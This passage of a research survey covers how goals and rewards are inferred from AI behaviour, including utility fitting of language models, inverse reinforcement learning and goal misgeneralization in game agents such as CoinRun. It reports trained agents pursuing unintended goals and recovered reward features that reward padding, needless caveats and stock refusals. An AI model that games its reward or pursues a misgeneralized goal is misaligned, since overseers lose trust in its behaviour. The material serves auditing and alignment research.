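The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle had one of four possible goals, one for each balloon, and could make occasional mistakes. A device's next move depended only on its previous move and whatever was in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different deterministic devices. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the observed moves, so lower is better.

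| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

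The difference of 6.85 for the straight path to the magenta balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The detour to the blue balloon also counts as agency, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

The verdict depends on which explanations the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation scored 64.5, where lower is better. It beat agents with a single fixed goal, which scored 92.1, but lost to agents that could occasionally switch goals, which scored 30.3. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call their definition of agency relative.

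In an idealized version of the test, the observer considers every computable explanation and gives each a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits. An explanation ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. This penalizes made-up utility functions, because a function that simply encodes a policy is about as long as the policy.

Comparing two explanations doesn't show that either is good. In the random run, the device explanation had a probability of 92%, but assigning each of the 100 moves a probability of one in four would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation.

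### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use chance as the baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over random guessing that an observer gets by assuming the system pursues a given utility function. To avoid assuming that the system is good at this, they consider every level of competence, and for each level they use the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, that policy has the form:

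p_β(a) ∝ exp(β × the expected utility of action a)

When β is 0, the choice is random. As β rises, the policy picks the best action more reliably. With n possible actions, the measure is:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log p_β(a) − log(1/n)]

The average is over the actions the system actually takes. When there are several decisions, the terms for each decision add up, and the formula for the policy accounts for later choices.

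In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese −1. The best β is log 2, about 0.69, because the formula then gives a probability of 0.8 for going towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing would give log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because β can be negative.

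The same calculation applies to the coffee robot's choice in B. When the coffee is always in C, the robot always goes right and scores 0.69 for pursuing coffee. If the coffee is in A half the time and the robot still always goes right, it finds the coffee half the time, so the best β is 0 and its score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the situations in which the system operates, and suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might continue to predict behaviour when those situations change.

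They tested the measure on a four-by-ten grid with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. The score for the official goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when they instead let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this well.

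The triviality problem returns if utility may depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. Scoring a language model for pursuing the text it writes would therefore be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A strongly goal-directed system may still score low if the observer leaves out the variable its goal concerns, so a low score doesn't prove that the system has no goal.

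*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with this definition and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. It argues that looking for goals inside a model doesn't avoid the difficulty, because researchers must still decide what counts as a goal. A follower of Dennett can accept much of this, but a score can depend on the observer's choice of variables and still be a fact about how well those variables predict behaviour.

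### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions about what they prefer, so it is practical to fit utility functions to them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models in *Utility Engineering*, using 500 outcomes that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact. Each question described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". These are mostly stated preferences, because the model says what it would choose but nothing happens as a result.

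The researchers asked most questions ten times and in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

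This is a real test, unlike the construction from whole histories. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the fitted model has to account for all of them with 1,000 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues checked it on comparisons they had left out of the fit, and its accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. Several other measures changed with scale or with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

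- Larger models chose more decisively, and their choices depended less on the order of the options.
- Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Coin tosses would produce circles in 25%.
- The utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When models had to work out the probabilities themselves, the correlation between the size of the error and the MMLU score was −0.68.
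- In questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. The researchers calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They got such rates by fitting a curve to each country, U = a log N + b, where N is the number of lives. Because of the logarithm, small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a difference of 1.15 in b gives a rate of ten to one.

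### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but changed the possible answers. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. In separate tests on survey questions, reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number often shifted a model's answers by more than a standard deviation of the differences between countries.

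Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, writing that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked outright and that only the overall pattern of forced choices reveals the bias. A ranking also appeared on Khan's four-point scale, so the forced choices are probably not just noise. But they describe what GPT-4o does when it has to favour someone, and it is misleading to say that a model is willing to trade ten lives for one when it takes the neutral option whenever it can. Neither experiment tested which kind of answer better predicts what the model would do in a real task affecting people in different countries.

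Some models also choose "A" whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and utilities fitted this way predicted new choices better. Mazeika and colleagues also tried seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings and labels, and long passages of unrelated software text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the outcomes similarly each time.

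Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, support this reply. They studied nine open-weight models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. But the models disagreed substantially, even about the most probable choices, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities became more alike as models grew.

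Averaging over orders can't remove every inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete. All seven models showed significant inconsistencies even with a fixed prompt and order.

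Their statistical test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. *Utility Engineering* allows each outcome its own variance, so some patterns that fail the test would still fit its model. A cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, would not fit, because the outcome with the higher mean utility in each pair must win more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may behave like the board of directors, with several consistent rankings that produce circles when combined. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. The number of rankings needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes. The researchers claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

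Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If an outcome were a medical treatment, the versions might range from slight relief to a complete cure. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version over any given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that alternative.

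On average, only 59.5% of these comparisons kept the right order across all seven versions. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models were not reliably better, but reasoning helped the whole GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | In order without reasoning | In order with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

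The test is strict, because a fall from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure. A looser measure of how closely each series fits a steadily rising or falling curve averaged 0.93 out of 1. The models also ranked the seven versions correctly 97% of the time when comparing them directly. Ajayi and colleagues could also accurately predict choices they had left out of the fit. These results suggest that the models respond to how desirable an outcome is, but not consistently enough for one exact ranking. The accuracy of a fitted utility therefore mainly measures how well it predicts choices, rather than how coherent the preferences are.

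### From a good fit to internal structure

A good fit alone implies only that the choices follow a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes. The fitted function would be the same whether the network made those choices by looking up a stored score for each outcome, by predicting what a typical person would answer, or by applying many separate habits that happen to agree.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This is evidence that the network represents something about each outcome that matches its later choices. But a model that had learned how desirable most people find things would also contain such a quantity, and a probe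 can read information that the network doesn't use when it chooses. As with a forecast of reward, the stronger test is to alter the quantity and see whether the choices change accordingly.

Mazeika and colleagues changed the choices of Llama 3.1 8B directly by training it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In free-form answers, the retrained model named its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before training. They interpret this as a sign that the model still used its utilities after training had changed them. But both percentages are low, and it could well be that training changed how the model answers questions about preferences and had much less effect on whatever determines its other choices.

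## Whether behaviour can reveal which reward an agent pursues

A fitted utility function can help predict an agent's next choice in a familiar setting. Knowing which reward the agent pursues would help predict what it will do in a new one, but often the only evidence of that reward is the agent's past behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from this behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the basic version, in which the agent behaves optimally. They wanted to teach machines by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing.

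Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy has a return of 0 and is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits a robot that fetches coffee and one that pushes against the wall all day equally well. Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats other policies by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but a wide margin is no evidence that the agent has that reward.

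More data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, because even an observer who knew exactly what the agent does in every state would still have many candidate rewards left. How much this matters depends on how those rewards differ.

### Rewards that differ only by shaping

Some reward functions look different but rank all policies in the same order. The bonus for reaching cell B, which Turner's argument about reward shaping brought up, is one case of a general method from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for the end of the episode. Then add this amount to the reward for each move from s to s′:

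γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The earlier bonus is a potential of 0.5 at B and 0 elsewhere. It adds 0.45 to the reward for moving from A to B and subtracts 0.5 for moving back. The return of a direct trip from A is still 0.9. A trip from A to B and back yields 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by repeating it.

The same cancellation happens on every route. Each potential comes in when the robot enters a cell and goes out, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting cell remains:

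shaped return = original return − Φ(start)

The robot can't change where it started, so the order of its policies stays the same. If it instead received a bonus of 0.45 for each move from A to B, with no penalty for leaving B, shuttling between the two cells would return 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.4, compared with 1.35 for fetching the coffee. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than potential-based shaping and positive scaling may alter the best policy.

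Shaping can even change the sign of a reward. With a potential of 3 at B, reaching the coffee gives a reward of −2 and moving from A to B gives 2.7. The best policy is still to fetch the coffee, so seeing the robot fetch it doesn't show that reaching the coffee has a positive reward.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions are still possible given unlimited data of various kinds. It assumes that the observer is right about the process that produced the data.

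| Unlimited data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Shaping, and how much worse the other actions are |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing, for moves that can happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
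| Preferences over lotteries between whole trajectories | The same, and the unit of reward |

Knowing every optimal action usually rules out the zero reward, because zero reward would make all actions optimal. But it doesn't reveal how bad a mistake is. A penalty of a millionth for hitting the wall fits the coffee robot's behaviour as well as a penalty of a million.

The behaviour of a noisily rational agent reveals more about its reward. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's optimal advantage). For the coffee robot, going left has an advantage of −0.09 in A and −0.19 in B. If β is 10, the robot goes left about 29% of the time in A and 13% in B, and an observer who knows β can calculate both advantages from these frequencies. An observer who wrongly thinks β is 5 infers advantages twice as large, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

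Noise also makes comparisons more informative. Someone who always picks the better of two clips reveals only which is better, but if they sometimes err as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the frequency of their errors reveals how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Their most favourable result also needs comparisons that trainers don't normally collect, such as between a single move and an empty clip. Comparisons between clips of equal length still don't reveal the constant that caused endless loops in Knox's grids.

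Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment that produced the data, because the rewards that fit the data agree on the best policy there. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only the order of outcomes, which may not be enough to choose between gambles in an environment with chance events.

### When the odds change

Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chance, and an agent always turns it down for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. The rewards for X and Y could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. Each pair gives the action an expected reward of 0.5, so each explains the choice. Even if the agent were noisily rational and we knew exactly how often it chose each option, we could infer only the expected reward of 0.5, not the separate rewards for X and Y.

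If X becomes 90% likely, the expected rewards become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and only the first pair of rewards makes the action worth taking. An assistant that had learned either of the other pairs would advise against the action, even though its reward function perfectly fit everything it had seen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose odds have changed, and any number, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that number as its expected reward in the new environment. In this example, the expected reward is 100 if X is worth 124.875 and Y is worth −123.875, and these values still average 0.5 at the old even odds. An observer who knew that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 could rule out such extremes, but the expected reward could still be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

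The result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. If reward depended only on the state and the action, the action would be worth 0.5 whatever the odds. Restricting reward in this way is hard to justify for many real goals, though. Someone who sends a robot for coffee over a slippery floor cares which direction it chooses only because that affects whether the coffee arrives.

### Goals and mistakes

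So far the observer has known how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy.

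The coffee robot's walk to the empty cell has at least three explanations of this kind. The robot may want coffee and have outdated beliefs, it may want to be in C and plan well, or it may want to stay away from C and reliably choose the worst option by its own standards. Every possible reward function is compatible with the walk, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

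Watching the robot in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows its whole policy. The observer also can't find a policy that does well whatever the true reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on regret, the return an agent loses by not following the best policy. If the agent has no information about the true reward, then for any policy it follows, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

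A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then point out three very short explanations that fit any policy:

- The planner always produces this policy, and the reward is zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.
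- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

The second is constructed in the same way as the made-up utility functions that fit every policy. All three are only slightly longer than a description of the policy itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because a planner and a reward together generate the policy.

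A realistic explanation of a person needs more detail than the empty ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what these people really wanted would have to specify the size of the bias for each product. If this detail adds only 20 bits, the 2^−n weighting that Orseau and colleagues used makes the realistic explanation about a million times less likely than the empty ones.

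We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any realistic explanation, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The new explanation describes a person who hates everything they seem to want and pursues it by mistake every time, but it is only a few symbols longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are simple in any reasonable programming language, but they only argue, without proof, that realistic ones are longer. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, but only by already knowing that explanation. The theorem also covers only policies. Developers of an AI system can examine its parameters and know how they trained it, which nobody can do with a person. This evidence could well show that the coffee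 robot has a stale table of values and does not represent cell C as a goal. Calling the stale table a mistake would still require a judgment about what counts as the robot's goal.

People constantly infer each other's goals from behaviour, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that a machine would need some of them too. A few may be enough, since their result leaves many options between assuming nothing and assuming that people are rational apart from random noise.

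### What narrows the candidates

If an observer can assume that the agent plans well, several environments are better than one. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics would settle everything except the harmless choice of scale and constant. Even two settings can go a long way. In the example with X and Y, suppose the agent is indifferent between the action and a certain 0.6 when X has a 60% chance, and between the action and a certain 0.3 when X has a 30% chance. This gives two equations:

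0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. The calculation assumes that the agent knows the odds each time. If the agent missed a change in the odds, the observer would solve the wrong equations.

The observer also needs to know how the agent discounts the future. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a biscuit now and a coffee in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the coffee must be worth about 2.9 biscuits, and with a factor of 0.99, about 1.1. If the coffee is a hundred steps away, it must be worth about 38,000 biscuits with the first factor and 2.7 with the second. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even slight errors about the discount or about how the environment works can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a serious practical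 problem because most methods assume a constant discount rate, which people don't have.

Experimenters can also intervene by moving the coffee. This distinguishes a reward for coffee from a reward for being in C, which no number of ordinary trips could do. It doesn't distinguish a robot pursuing a reward for being in C from one that goes right out of habit, but the experimenter could test for that by updating the robot's map and seeing whether it turns round. If it does, the earlier trip was probably a mistake. This inference has its own normative assumption, that a mistake is something an agent stops doing once it is better informed, but few people would reject it.

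Another option is to learn both the planner and the reward from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the two in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Inference usually yields an approximation, so researchers who know the true reward function need a way to score the inferred one. Comparing the reward values directly is misleading, because multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while changing a reward from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses it.

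In 2021, Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two reward functions. It removes the effect of shaping by averaging over a fixed set of states and actions, then converts the correlation ρ between the resulting rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exact opposites. EPIC ignores how the environment responds to actions. A later measure, DARD, uses some of this information, but its developers did not prove that a small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward.

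Skalse and Abate's STARC metrics (for "standardised reward comparison") depend fully on the environment. One version has three steps:

1. Choose any policy, and replace the reward for each action with that action's advantage under the policy. This removes shaping, along with any difference in how an action's expected reward divides among its outcomes.
2. Divide all the numbers by their overall size, which removes the unit.
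3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The coffee robot's chosen policy here is "always go right", which gives the same advantages as before. The table compares four other reward functions with the original. The ordinary distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over the robot's four possible moves.

| Change to the original reward | Ordinary distance | STARC distance | Best policy |
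|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for the coffee instead of 1 | 99 | 0 | Fetch the coffee |
| Shaping with a potential of 0.5 at B | 0.84 | 0 | Fetch the coffee |
| Penalty of 1 for hitting the wall | 1 | 0.46 | Fetch the coffee |
| 0.2 added to every move | 0.4 | 1 | Avoid the coffee |

Adding 0.2 to the reward for every move is the smallest of the four changes by ordinary distance but the largest possible by STARC. The STARC result is correct, because the new return is always 2 minus 0.8 times the old one, which reverses every ranking of policies. The wall penalty keeps the best policy but changes the order of worse ones, so its STARC distance isn't 0.

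Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance limits how much true return anyone can lose by preferring policies according to the wrong reward. They also prove that when the distance is large, some such preference loses a lot of true return. Both guarantees hold only for the environment and discount used to calculate the distance. For example, when X and Y are equally likely, a reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y has a STARC distance of 0 from its reverse, but the two rewards favour opposite choices once X becomes 90% likely.

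### Recovering a language model's reward

Several groups have tried to infer a language model's training reward from what it writes. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the reward themselves so that they could check the inferred reward against it. They also treated each reply as a single action, which avoids most of the problems with discounting and later consequences.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then fitted a new reward to score the trained models' non-toxic outputs above the original models' toxic ones. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

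They also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, slightly below the 6.7% reached with the true reward. The larger model's probability fell only slightly, from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and 22.3% with the recovered one.

Joselowitz and colleagues' method produced a different reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a task. Part of the variety comes from the arbitrary constant.

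Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. They updated it after each of five batches of evidence, and it narrowed every time. A policy trained on the reward from the first batch avoided toxic words by producing incoherent text that wandered off topic, repeated itself and ended abruptly. Training on rewards from the later batches reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. On a harder task, helpfulness, the recovered reward ranked the trained model's answer above the original model's only about 73% of the time.

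Bou and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, so their distribution can narrow around the best reward of that form even if the true reward has a different form. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Some of that correlation follows from the arithmetic, because a model of this kind calculates uncertainty as a weighted measure of how extreme the text's features are.

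The closest match so far between recovered and true rewards comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models, then trained a new network to score one answer from the trained model above four from the original. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward and agreed with it on 84% to 88% of pairs. When they trained the original model on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the first trained model 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

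They acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only for one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour. That may be enough for auditing. They broke the recovered reward down into features and found some that rewarded padding and needless caveats, and others that rewarded stock refusals. Finding these features required a small set of answers already labelled as reward hacking, so the method is less useful against kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed yet. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes recovered rewards easier to inspect in another way. A language model writes candidate reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit an expert's behaviour. Readable code helps people spot a bad reward, but two different programs can still fit the same behaviour.

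Beigi and colleagues' method relies on the same formula as direct preference optimization, which was approximately right for their model because of how they had trained it. Developers often know how their own systems were trained, which gives them an advantage over anyone trying to infer what a person wants. But the reward the method recovers doesn't show what the model pursues. A model that had become less inclined to write insults and a model that tried to predict and satisfy a toxicity classifier could produce the same text, and the method would recover the same reward from both. An experimenter could distinguish them by telling each model that the classifier now rewards something else and seeing whether its answers change.

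## Whether a trained goal comes apart from its reward in small agents

Small agents allow the clearest tests of what training produces, because the experimenter wrote the reward function and can change the agent's environment. The coffee robot's trip to the empty cell was one such test, worked out by hand. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran similar tests on neural networks that play video games. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in an unfamiliar setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. In a capability failure, the agent instead gets stuck or acts at random.

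### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

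The reward function was correct throughout, since it rewarded reaching the coin wherever the coin was. The agents scored badly on the same function they had been trained on, so their behavior was not specification gaming.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often on its way to the right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid dying and getting stuck, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the coin more often than this, so seeing the coin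 may have had some effect on it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ignored it far less often at test, and with more randomization they ignored it even less. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

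Agents in other games learned different substitutes for the rewarded goal. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was most of the task. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. This behavior fits Byrnes's worry that an agent may keep valuing a means after the reason for valuing it is gone.

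### What the critic valued

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, so Langosco and colleagues could check whether the coin agent's critic had learned to value the coin. They compared its forecasts for 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin in view. The forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The policy, however, had learned to move right, while the critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest forecast just before the agent reached the wall. An agent guided by those forecasts would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

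Byrnes's account concerns agents that consult their value function when choosing actions, but a PPO agent chooses actions using its policy alone. Training the policy and value function on the same rewards can leave them with different errors, so the value function may not show which goal the agent pursues.

### Cheese channels in a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes, each with the cheese confined to a different-sized area in the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the network trained with cheese in a five-by-five area. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that area and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

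Whether it did so depended on the maze. A formula that used three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, as though the cheese attracted the network more when it looked close. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and the situation determines which one it pursues.

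The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the active spot followed the cheese. To find out whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with values recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze.

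These edits are better evidence than a probe because they show that the channels affect what the agent does. But they don't locate a goal, because the channels could simply record where the cheese is. In that case, an edit would give the agent a false belief about the cheese's location, and the tendency to approach cheese would lie somewhere else. Another experiment fits this reading. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the network's activity often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding that difference didn't make the agent seek cheese more.

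Editing the channels also gave only partial control over the agent. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The agent was hard to steer towards some parts of the maze, especially those far from its usual route to the corner.

Not all networks give each target its own channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a smaller network that collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. The same channels respond to all four objects, but at different strengths. In a maze without locks, the network went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same constant to every number in a layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. The author warns that an edit like this may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from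 the one it normally uses to choose.

### One score per object

Testing an agent with one misplaced coin reveals little about what else it would pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave many agents different training histories and measured their choices among many objects. Each agent learned to reach an object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1.

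The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on eight different second goals. This made 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all. Each test maze held two objects. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

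In training, these agents had only one object to find, so they never needed to choose consistently between two. Brown and Young used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent, on three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This average covers all 298 agents in the study, including others that had trained with an unrewarded object in the maze.

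The scores show that shape generally influenced the agents' learned preferences more than colour did, and that the cross had the most influence of all. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

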